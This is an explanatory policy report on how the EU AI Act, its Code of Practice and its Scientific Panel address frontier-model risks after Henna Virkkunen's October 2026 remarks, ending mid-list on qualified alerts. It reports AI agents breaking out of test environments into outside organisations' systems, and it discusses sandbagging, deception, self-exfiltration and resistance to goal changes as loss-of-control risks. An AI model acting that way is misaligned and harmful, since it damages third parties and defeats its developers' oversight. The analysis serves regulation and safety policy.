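# Henna Virkkunen's defence of the EU AI Act and its 60-expert panel, October 2026

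## What Virkkunen said, and the law she was defending

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It has been in force since August 2024, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces its rules for the models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. On 9 October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Reuters that the Act can deal with "rogue" AI, meaning systems that escape human control. She also said a panel of 60 scientists would help regulators apply it.

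Virkkunen is a Finnish politician and a former member of the European Parliament. In October 2024, while still a candidate for her Commission post, she set out her plans for AI, telecoms and the regulation of large technology companies in written answers, which Agence Europe covered in *Henna Virkkunen promises to pursue digital policy focused on competitiveness*. Her job, as the European Commission describes it, also includes enforcing the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's main laws on online platforms. She was defending her own department's law, since the officials who enforce the AI Act's rules for large models also work within her portfolio.

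Reuters spoke to Virkkunen after a summer in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into outside organisations while their developers were testing them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's broke into three other organisations. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) quotes her answer. She said that the safety of very capable models was a hot topic everywhere and that "we in Europe are well equipped for that", because "the AI Act covers the whole life cycle of these models". Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), a reprint of the Reuters story, gives the fullest account of the rest of what she said.

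### Five claims

"Well equipped" is too vague to test. The reasons she gave for it are more definite, and there are five of them.

1. The Act covers the whole life cycle of a model, so regulators can deal with safety problems as the technology advances. The hard case is a model that has not left its test environment, the closed-off computer system in which a developer tries it out. Many of the Act's duties begin when a company places a model on the EU market, which means making it available there for the first time, and the summer's break-ins happened during tests. Five days after the interview, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the break-ins had raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing at all.

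2. Regulators are telling companies how to evaluate their models and how much time to set aside for it. How much this is worth depends on what evaluation the Act demands and on whether the Commission has the people to judge the results. Virkkunen was less confident about evaluation in another interview, with European Newsroom, a joint project of European news agencies. According to InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026), a Ukrainian account of that interview, she said that some models had become so powerful that evaluating them was getting harder, and that fierce competition risked bringing products to market without enough testing. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a German report of 9 October, described her as urging companies to release new models only after successful safety tests. Urging is weaker than requiring.

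3. Recommendations from the 60 experts, who come from universities and other institutions, will inform this process. Reuters put this in the future tense, and the Commission had appointed the panel only in June. The claim therefore turns on what the experts may do under the Act, above all their right to send the Commission a formal warning about a dangerous model, and on whether they have done any of it yet.

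4. The Act is not outdated. Some technology companies say it is. Virkkunen replied that lawmakers had anticipated new developments by requiring risk assessments, the involvement of outside experts and continued monitoring. There is something to this: a duty to assess whatever risks a model brings ages more slowly than a list of forbidden technologies. But Anthropic's models broke into other organisations during cybersecurity tests, so the testing was itself the occasion of the harm. The exact wording of the duties bears on her claim, and so does the detail of what went wrong at the two companies.

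5. The Commission is already questioning companies, Chinese ones included. At the turn of August to September it sent requests for information, which are formal demands for documents or answers, to more than 30 AI companies. This is the easiest of her claims to confirm. Whether it counts for much depends on what the Commission asked and what it does with the replies, which Virkkunen said she was still assessing.

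The Reuters story put the possible fines at up to 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, but that ceiling applies to violations of the Act's outright bans. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, gives a lower ceiling of €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, for providers of general-purpose models, meaning the companies that develop them and put them on the market. The lower ceiling is the relevant one in a dispute about a model's safety. Reuters also wrote that the Commission had not identified the companies it contacted, but in InternetUA's account Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic herself.

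The claim about the life cycle matters most. If the Act's duties start only when a model goes on sale, the guidance, the experts and the questionnaires might all work as she described and still come too late for an agent that breaks out of a laboratory before then.

### How her position developed

In mid-2025 Virkkunen had talked about the Act mainly as something to ease. At a meeting of EU digital ministers in Luxembourg that June, she said that if technical standards were late, "we should not rule out postponing some parts of the AI Act". Report's *EU could postpone flagship AI rules, tech chief says* (2025) carried the remark from Politico. A month later, when companies and several governments were asking for a pause, the Commission seemed to rule one out. Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025) quoted its reply, "there is no stop the clock".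 By November the Commission was again open to changes. Kroet (2025), in *EU tech chief eyes AI Act amendments to create legal certainty*, reported from the Web Summit in Lisbon that "targeted amendments" would follow within a week. These became the delay described below.

She began speaking publicly about AI agents the next spring. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*, reports that she said on 16 April that the Act already covers agents, mainly through its rules on general-purpose AI. The same report adds that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, was still assessing the new risks that agents pose. This is in slight tension with her October statement that lawmakers had foreseen such developments, but the two are compatible, because a law can require companies to look for risks that nobody had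 described when parliament voted on it.

After the break-ins she spoke more openly of danger. In late August she told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that the EU counts the loss of human control over AI among the most serious security risks. Anadolu Agency's *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control* (2026) quotes her as saying "I wouldn’t say I'm afraid of it", but adding that the risk "must continue to be taken into account". She pointed to the AI Act as the remedy because it requires providers to assess risks continuously and keep safety mechanisms in place. She said models need assessment and monitoring "including after they enter the market". The dispute over the break-ins concerns the earlier stage, before models enter the market.

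Borak (2026), in *EU seeks to get ahead of AI risks with regulation, Virkkunen says*, reports a statement from the same days that instead emphasises hostile actors who might exploit AI. The threats call for different protections, because a law that keeps a model out of a criminal's hands does not stop the model from misbehaving while its own developer is running it.

In early September, Virkkunen made her case at a G20 meeting on innovation in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Her hosts were arguing the opposite, and Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, had just launched the "Carolina Principles", which urge governments not to create new AI rules or regulators. According to Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026), Virkkunen answered that Americans get similar protections in other ways, often through the courts. *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*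 (Stan, 2026) quotes her summary of the difference: "In Europe, we have regulation in advance". She also said that US states have hundreds of rules of their own.

The comparison holds better for some harms than for others. Stan's American example is a settlement in which Meta agreed with 51 attorneys general to limit teenagers' time on its platforms. A court can order such limits after the damage is visible. For the most advanced models, the closest American counterpart in Axios' report is a voluntary scheme that lets the government examine a model for up to 30 days before release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had taken part. The EU had not settled its own approach to testing before release either, and Virkkunen told Axios that it was still working on a "blueprint".

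By October the Commission was defending the Act firmly against equally firm doubts. Three days after Google disclosed that one of its Gemini models had also entered the systems of three companies during a test, Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal experts were questioning how far the Commission's powers extend. AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) gave the official reply on 6 October, which was that the Act is powerful enough because it forces companies to assess and reduce risks, under threat of huge fines or even bans. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that Virkkunen, at the RAID Conference, called the Act a strong basis for dealing with AI agents and promised to keep seeking an international agreement. In the Reuters interview days later, she repeated the main argument she had made to Yle in August,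 now supported by the panel and the questionnaires.

### The AI Act in outline

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and lawmakers adopted it in June 2024. It applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market, according to the law firm Cooley, so the Commission can send questions to American and Chinese developers.

Its original design sorts AI systems by what people use them for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk:

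- Unacceptable risk: the Act bans nine practices outright. They include social scoring, emotion recognition at work or in schools, and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases.
- High risk: uses that can seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps to run critical infrastructure. These are lawful, but providers must meet strict requirements.
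- Limited risk: here the main duty is openness. A chatbot must tell users that they are talking to a machine, and deepfakes must carry a label.
- Minimal or no risk: everything else. The Commission places most AI systems in these two lower levels.

A model such as the one behind ChatGPT fits badly into this scheme because it can write a poem, screen job applicants or look for security holes in a company's network, and its developer often does not know which a customer intends. The problem was not yet pressing when the Commission drafted its proposal. ChatGPT appeared in 2022 and gave the negotiations new urgency, according to The Star's *In world first, EU's sweeping AI law enters into force* (2024). The final Act has separate rules for "general-purpose AI models", which can do a wide range of tasks and serve as the base for many products, including AI agents.

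Under those rules, every provider of a general-purpose model must document certain information for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of the most advanced models have further duties because those models may pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for a risk of large-scale harm that comes from a model's own abilities. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights, and loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop a model. An agent that leaves its test environment and attacks a stranger's servers raises at least two of these dangers, loss of control and cyber offence. The Act's rules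 therefore address the subject of the Reuters interview, and the argument is over when they become binding.

Enforcement follows the same division between models and uses. The AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models. It also supervises AI systems built on their provider's own models (such as OpenAI's ChatGPT) and systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities in the member states supervise other AI systems, except those used by EU institutions, which the European Data Protection Supervisor handles. The AI Office is therefore the relevant enforcer for the companies in this story. According to WSGR Data Advisor, its powers include demanding documents, accessing models to evaluate them, ordering providers to reduce risks, and fining them.

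### The timetable and the Digital Omnibus

The Act's duties take effect in stages, and in 2026 lawmakers changed the schedule through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Lewis Silkin (2026) describes it as the first formal set of amendments to the Act.

The European Commission gave a practical reason for delaying the rules on high-risk systems. Companies were to comply from 2 August 2026, and they needed technical standards that set out how to do so. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these in May 2023 and wanted them by August 2025. The bodies missed the date, and the Commission concluded that companies should have more time. It also had a political reason. *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), its press release on the deal of 7 May, presented the Omnibus as part of a drive to make European business more competitive.

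| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | The first eight bans take effect |
| August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models begin |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus |
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models; new transparency duties begin |
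| December 2026 | A ninth ban takes effect, on AI that produces non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material |
| December 2027 and August 2028 | The postponed high-risk duties begin |

The Omnibus gives companies much longer to comply with the rules for high-risk systems, but it left intact, and perhaps slightly strengthened, the part of the Act that Virkkunen relied on in her October defence. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, which discussed the proposal while it was still being negotiated, points out that the delay does not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the amendment expanded the Office's enforcement powers.

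Another gap in the timetable matters more for the break-ins. Providers of general-purpose models had duties from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Both companies disclosed their break-ins shortly before that date. Reuters reported that Anthropic made its announcement on 30 July and OpenAI some days earlier (Foo, 2026).

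## What the AI Act requires of the most capable models

The duties Virkkunen relied on in the interview apply only to a small class of models, those "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a general-purpose model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure this directly, so lawmakers used the amount of computation in training as a proxy. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication). The amendments of July 2026 did not change this threshold, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* shows.

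### The compute threshold

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give companies a rule of thumb for estimating the compute behind a large language model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of training tokens (the words and pieces of words it learns from). The six is a rough count of the work per parameter for each token: about two operations when the model makes a prediction and four more when the training procedure corrects it. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

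6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵

The model's training compute is a fifth above the threshold. With half as much training text, it would be 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and the presumption would not apply.

The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token. It gives too high a figure for the many large models that use only some of their parameters at a time. Companies can instead estimate computation by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. One of the Commission's examples assumes H100 chips running at half their peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At this rate, the model above would need about 6.7 million chip-hours, or four weeks on 10,000 chips.

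Companies must generally count toward the threshold all compute that adds to the model's abilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic training data, even samples the developer throws away. Safety tests and failed experiments do not count. Neither does the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation. This last exclusion leaves a gap, because a developer can pass on much of a large model's ability to a small one that stays under the threshold.

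The Commission also allows estimates to be off by 30% in either direction. A company whose model took 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations could report 0.95 × 10²⁵ and be within the margin, if that was its honest best estimate. This hardly matters for the leading developers, because their flagship models are not borderline cases.

A more serious worry is that the threshold will catch too many models. It was raised by the chairs and vice-chairs of the groups that drafted the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, the voluntary document of July 2025 that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces their statement along with the chapter's text. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the strictest rules, and gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models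 they meant. But they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10²⁵ within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the figure, also consider measures of capability, or make it quick and reliable for a company to contest the presumption. Under Article 51, the Commission must adjust the threshold when necessary. It was still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

### Notification and designation

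Article 52 requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission interprets this strictly. Because developers plan their training and reserve chips in advance, its guidelines call for them to estimate the total compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks start then, so the Commission may be notified before the model has been trained. The notice must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the company arrived at it.

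The company may argue in the same notice that its model is an exception. It must supply evidence, such as benchmark scores or forecasts of them, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. It cannot win an exception by pointing to its safeguards, because in the Commission's view a dangerous model with good safeguards still poses systemic risk, and the safeguards are part of how the company meets its duties. A better argument is that the model is no longer close to the most advanced. The Commission judges this by comparing the model with its rivals at the time of notification, so companies that release middling models late can use this argument.

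The Commission can also apply these rules to a model below the threshold by designating it. It can do so on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, the Scientific Panel's formal warning, if it finds under the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act that the model's abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the leading models. Designation can therefore cover the distilled model described above, but only if somebody notices that model first. A company can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months if it has new reasons. If a provider doesn't report that its model has crossed the threshold, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the provider for failing to report it.

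### The four duties in Article 55

Providers in this class must also meet the Article 53 duties that apply to all providers of general-purpose models. Developers of free and open-source models are normally exempt from the documentation duties in that article, but not if their models pose systemic risk. Article 54 requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there.

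Article 55 then adds four duties, in about 120 words. The wording below follows the amended text that Eduverse reproduces.

1. Evaluate the model. The provider must use standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, and this includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The article does not name any test or set a pass mark. Nor does it require the testers to come from outside the company.

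2. Assess and reduce systemic risks at the level of the Union. The article extends this to risks that stem from a model's development as well as its sale and use. The European Commission expects the work to continue through the whole life cycle, which in its reading begins with the large pre-training run. This is the basis of Virkkunen's claim about the life cycle, although whether the duties actually bind a company before it releases a model is the central dispute over the summer's break-ins.

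3. Report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and where appropriate to national authorities, together with possible remedies. The provider must also keep records of them. In the guidelines the Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model among these incidents, including cyberattacks and cases in which a model copies its own parameters out of the company's systems.

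4. Keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure. On its face this duty protects the model from thieves and saboteurs. It does not mention protecting other people's computers from the model, which would have to come under the duty to reduce systemic risks.

This wording gives engineers little practical guidance. It doesn't specify how many tests are enough or how soon "without undue delay" means. Most of these details are in the Code of Practice.

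### How the Code turns the duties into steps

Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission and the member states' AI Board accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which covers Article 55. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called that chapter the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

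A company that follows the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI first writes a safety and security framework, which sets out how it will judge and control its models' risks. It must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before placing that model on the market. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

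#### Finding the risks

Every company must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other risks, using broad headings such as public health and fundamental rights. The Code lists possible sources of loss of control, including deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to having its goals changed. The drafters separately ask companies to consider "lawlessness", a tendency to act without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person in the same position would have. An agent that breaks into a stranger's network to finish a task fits that description fairly well, and the drafters wrote it a year before the break-ins. This supports Virkkunen's claim that the rules anticipated new developments, at least in naming the danger.

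#### Testing

For each risk, the company develops scenarios of how harm could occur and tests the model against them. It must bring out the model's full abilities, with at least as much skill as the people who might misuse it, and guard against "sandbagging", where a model deliberately performs below its ability in a test. The testers need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time, and under the Code at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.

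Virkkunen was probably referring to that figure when she said that regulators were telling companies how much time to set aside for evaluation. If so, she was right that a number exists, but it is an example in a voluntary code, and the Act sets no minimum evaluation time.

The Code also requires the company to have qualified, independent outsiders test the model, in addition to running its own tests. These evaluators must not depend on the company financially or managerially. A company may do without them if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This second exception may get some use, since the Commission conceded in its 2025 guidelines that the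 field of external evaluators was still developing and that their methods might at first be inconsistent.

#### Deciding whether to go ahead

The company must then judge whether the risks are acceptable, using "systemic risk tiers" that it has set itself. Each tier marks a level of ability. For cyber offence, a company might define one tier as the ability to break into a well-defended corporate network without human help, and describe in advance the protections it would add once a model reached that level. The Code requires the tiers for the four named risks to be measurable and to include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company must also leave a safety margin in case its tests underestimated the model or somebody gets round the safeguards.

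If the risks are not acceptable, the company must add protections and repeat the assessment before proceeding. Where necessary, it must also restrict the model, withdraw it or keep it off the market.

The security rules work in a similar way. The company names the attackers it means to withstand, which must include insiders and criminal groups of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The Code counts AI models themselves among possible insiders. To stop a model from copying itself out, it calls for sandboxes, closed-off computing environments like those developers use for tests. This purpose is narrower than the problem of the summer, since an agent can attack another company without copying its own parameters elsewhere, but a sandbox the model could not escape would prevent both.

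#### Reporting to the AI Office

The company must send the AI Office a model report by the time the model goes on the market. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would invalidate that judgement. It includes the test results and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can examine raw material as well as the company's summary. It also includes outside evaluators' reports where confidentiality allows. A company acting in good faith may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must provide its justification for accepting the risks without delay.

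The company must send an update for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. A serious incident or a near miss can also make an update necessary.

When a serious incident does occur, the Code replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
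| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and a model copying out its own parameters | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed and what the company is doing about it. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days after that.

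The five-day deadline covers cyberattacks in which the company's model was directly or indirectly involved. The wording doesn't limit it to attacks on the company itself, so a serious breach at another organisation would also be covered. The five days begin only when the company learns that its model was involved. A company that takes two months to discover its agent's part in a break-in has not missed the deadline, though it may well have failed in its separate commitment to keep track of such events.

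### Who has signed

In September 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three companies whose models entered outside systems during tests, so all three have accepted the chapter described above. Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Mistral AI also signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and must show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright.

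Meta is not on the list of signatories. It declined to sign when the Code came out, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported. The large Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, are not on the list either.

If a company that has not signed the Code offers a model in the EU that meets the test in Article 51, Article 55 still applies to it in full. The amended text requires the company to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Under the Commission's guidelines, it should report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient, for instance by comparing them point by point with the Code. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models, because the Office will know less about how it works. For signatories, the Commission mainly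 checks whether they follow the Code, and it may take their compliance into account when it sets a fine.

So the Code is voluntary only in a limited sense, because it is the easiest route to compliance and companies that take another will probably be measured against it anyway. But signing it does not guarantee that a company complies with the law. Only following a harmonised European standard creates a legal presumption of compliance, and the Code is meant to serve until such standards are available.

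According to the guidelines, providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The three models that the Code's chairs named as typical of the class were all on the EU market by July 2025, so they qualify for the later deadline.

### How much rests on the companies' word

The obvious objection to this system is that companies make most of the judgements themselves. A company estimates its own compute, writes its own framework, defines its own risk tiers, chooses its outside evaluators and then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Code regulates how the company reaches that decision but sets no fixed limit, such as a level of hacking ability at which a model must stay off the market. In principle, two companies with equally dangerous models could reach opposite conclusions while both following the Code.

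The standard itself comes partly from the industry. Companies must generally use methods that are at least state of the art, which the Code defines as going beyond best practice, and best practice is what the providers of such models accept among themselves. One company's improvement can therefore raise the standard for everyone, but this approach works less well if all the companies neglect the same thing.

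A company that sets its tiers absurdly high still has to defend them in writing to the AI Office, with test results and random samples attached, and the Office can ask for more samples. But the Office may not have enough skilled people to recognise a weak defence. The Code's chairs were worried about this, and in their statement they called for the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

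The main argument for leaving so much open is that general goals age better than fixed technical rules, which is also the reasoning behind Virkkunen's claim that the Act is not outdated. According to a recital in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, AI develops so quickly that companies should read the text in light of its purpose if it is to remain useful. The Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is good evidence for this view. It is the most rigid technical rule in this part of the law, and within a year of the Act's entry into force the chairs were already warning that it might soon apply to the wrong models.

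This is a convincing reason to leave the choice of tests open, but a weaker one for letting the company decide how much risk is acceptable, because the question of who should have that authority does not need a new answer each time models improve. Lawmakers could have kept the methods flexible and still required the AI Office to approve the most capable models before release. The Commission can order a company to reduce risks or recall a model, but under the Code the Office might not see the company's full reasons for releasing a model until the day it goes on sale.

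## The Scientific Panel of 60 experts

The Scientific Panel exists partly to help the AI Office judge whether a company has made a good case for releasing a model. Its 60 members can advise on almost anything to do with the most capable models, but the only significant formal power they have without the AI Office's agreement is to send a warning.

### How the Commission chose the members

*Article 68* of the AI Act requires the European Commission to set up a panel of independent experts to help enforce the Act, mainly its rules for general-purpose models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out most of the details. It caps the panel at 60 members because the Commission wanted a wide range of expertise in a group small enough to function.

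The Commission took applications from 16 June to 14 September 2025, according to the online guide *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Applicants needed a PhD or equivalent experience. Under the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025), they also had to show expertise in at least one of eight fields:

- evaluating what general-purpose models can do and tend to do
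- methods of assessing risk
- technical safeguards, such as safety training and content filters
- risks from misuse and deployment, including chemical and biological weapons and manipulation
- cyber offence
- the security of the companies' own systems, including models that copy themselves out
- emergent risks, such as deceptive behaviour and "containment failures"
- measuring the computation used in training

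Therefore, a year before agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments, the Commission was looking for people who understood containment failures.

The panel must also have at least one and at most three nationals of each EU country and of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which belong to the European Economic Area. The Commission may depart from the minimum if a country has no suitable applicant or if filling its seat would leave gaps in expertise. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these 30 countries. Gender counts only as a tie-breaker. If two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission must prefer the one from the underrepresented gender.

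The national quotas drew criticism before the Commission had picked any experts. Kai Zenner, a European Parliament adviser who had worked on the AI Act negotiations, blamed them on the member states in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025). He said the member states had to approve the implementing regulation and used that power to get the quotas. He doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus could each supply an expert in such a new field. He wanted the Commission to use the exception and choose on merit from the hundreds of applicants. He particularly wanted independent evaluators who had tested advanced models, and people in their twenties and thirties who would do the work.

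The European Commission's list of members includes at least one national of every EU country, one Norwegian and one Icelander, but nobody from Liechtenstein. Seven countries have the maximum of three: Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden. The rules allowed at most 12 members from outside the European Economic Area, and the Commission chose 11: two Canadians, two Britons, two Americans and one national each of Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine. The quotas may have kept some better candidates off the panel, but they left plenty of room for specialists. The rule of one expert per country could determine at most 30 of the 60 seats, and many of those would have gone to people from the same countries anyway.

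### Who they are

The European Commission announced the appointments on 1 June 2026 in its press release *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*. Members serve for 24 months, and the Commission can renew their terms. They serve in a personal capacity, which means they don't represent their employers, and they can't send a substitute.

Most of the experts work in academia, according to the European Commission, and the rest in organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. ELLIS (2026), a research network, counts ten of its affiliates on the panel. The University of Cambridge lists three current and two former members of its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence on the panel, so about one expert in twelve has a connection with the centre.

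The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is a professor at that centre. The vice-chair is Nicolas Moës, from Belgium. The panel nominated both from among its members, although under the implementing regulation the Commission makes the formal appointment.

The best-known member is probably Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. He also co-chairs the United Nations' similarly named Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 experts and no role in enforcing EU law.

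In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's warnings to monitor models from that August until the Commission gained its full powers a year later. The panel did not exist for the first ten months of that period.

### Independence from the companies

Article 68 requires the experts to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Under the Commission's call for applications, members may not work for a provider or have a contract with one from the day they apply until the end of their term. The implementing regulation can be read as slightly more lenient because it refers to relationships that "could affect" an expert's independence, which leaves some room to argue about a small or unrelated contract.

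Applicants can have past ties but must declare them on a form that goes back five years and covers jobs, consultancy, unpaid posts, advisory boards and research funding, including money that went to their institution. They must also declare current shareholdings, patents and the interests of close relatives. Commission officials then decide whether a declared interest is a conflict. If it is, they can reject the applicant or appoint the person with restrictions, such as staying out of certain meetings, drafting work or votes. The Commission must publish appointed members' declarations, and members must update them when their circumstances change.

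The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, had argued against this kind of approach a year earlier. In a letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), it wrote that AI companies had spent so heavily on think tanks and universities that officials could not "actively manage" conflicts of interest, as the Act requires, and could only avoid them by excluding anyone with a conflict. ICCL said the Commission should put candidates with conflicts on the Advisory Forum, a separate body described below, if it ran short of candidates. It also warned that a company could get a decision overturned if the panel behind it was not objectively impartial, as had happened in a pharmaceuticals case in March 2024.

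Zenner took nearly the opposite view. The best researchers often have some link to industry, through grants, policy work or contracts for testing models. He saw no problem with this if enough panel members had no such ties and the group as a whole was impartial.

Zenner is right that a ban on all past links would exclude many of the people who know most about how unreleased models behave under test, since outsiders can seldom study these models without the developer's cooperation. But his remedy, a balanced group, doesn't fully answer ICCL's legal point, because the panel seldom needs to act as 60 people. The Commission can appoint one member to lead a given task as rapporteur and two contributors, and a court would presumably look at those three. The implementing regulation requires the Commission to consider conflicts of interest each time it assigns a task. This seems to be the most important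 safeguard, and journalists and rival companies can check whether the Commission applies it because the declarations of interest are public.

### The AI Board and the Advisory Forum

Two other bodies advise on the AI Act, and their roles are easy to mix up with the panel's.

The AI Board brings together the member states. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) records that, on 18 November 2026, governments compared their experience of applying the Act, such as appointing national authorities and dealing with banned practices. Ireland chaired the meeting because it held the presidency of the EU Council. Under new rules, the Board will elect its own chair for a two-year term.

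Interest groups give their views through the Advisory Forum. Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026) reports that the Forum has 174 members from academia, civil society and industry. It also has five permanent members: the EU's fundamental rights agency, the EU's cybersecurity agency and three standards bodies (FRA, 2026). In November the Forum elected two co-chairs, one from a digital rights organisation to represent its non-commercial members and one from a Portuguese analytics company to represent its commercial members, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*.

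AI companies can sit on the Forum, where everyone knows whom they represent, but their employees can't join the Scientific Panel. The panel is also the only one of the three bodies that can issue a qualified alert.

### What the panel can do

Most of the panel's tasks under Article 68 are advisory. It can help the AI Office develop tests and benchmarks for general-purpose models. It can advise on whether a model should be classified as having systemic risk, which may be useful when a company contests the compute threshold or a small model performs like a large one. It can also help write the templates that companies fill in.

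National authorities can also ask the experts for help, for example when they investigate an AI product that raises technical questions their own staff can't answer. They must apply through the AI Office and explain why they need the help. The AI Office has two weeks to accept or refuse, taking into account how busy the panel is and whether other countries are getting their share of its help. If it accepts, the Commission appoints a rapporteur and two contributors.

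Individual members may also test models as part of a Commission investigation. Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and it may choose them from the panel. Before appointing a panel member, the Commission must check whether the job would compromise the person's other work for the panel. If it would, the Commission must give that panel work to somebody else.

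### The qualified alert, step by step

The qualified alert is the panel's only formal power that does not depend on a request from the AI Office. The Act sets out the grounds for an alert, in the text reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 90* page, and the implementing regulation sets out the procedure.

1. The experts need "reason to suspect" either that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. They do not have to prove anything. The words "at Union level" may be the harder part, because a single break-in at a single company would not obviously qualify unless it pointed to a wider danger.

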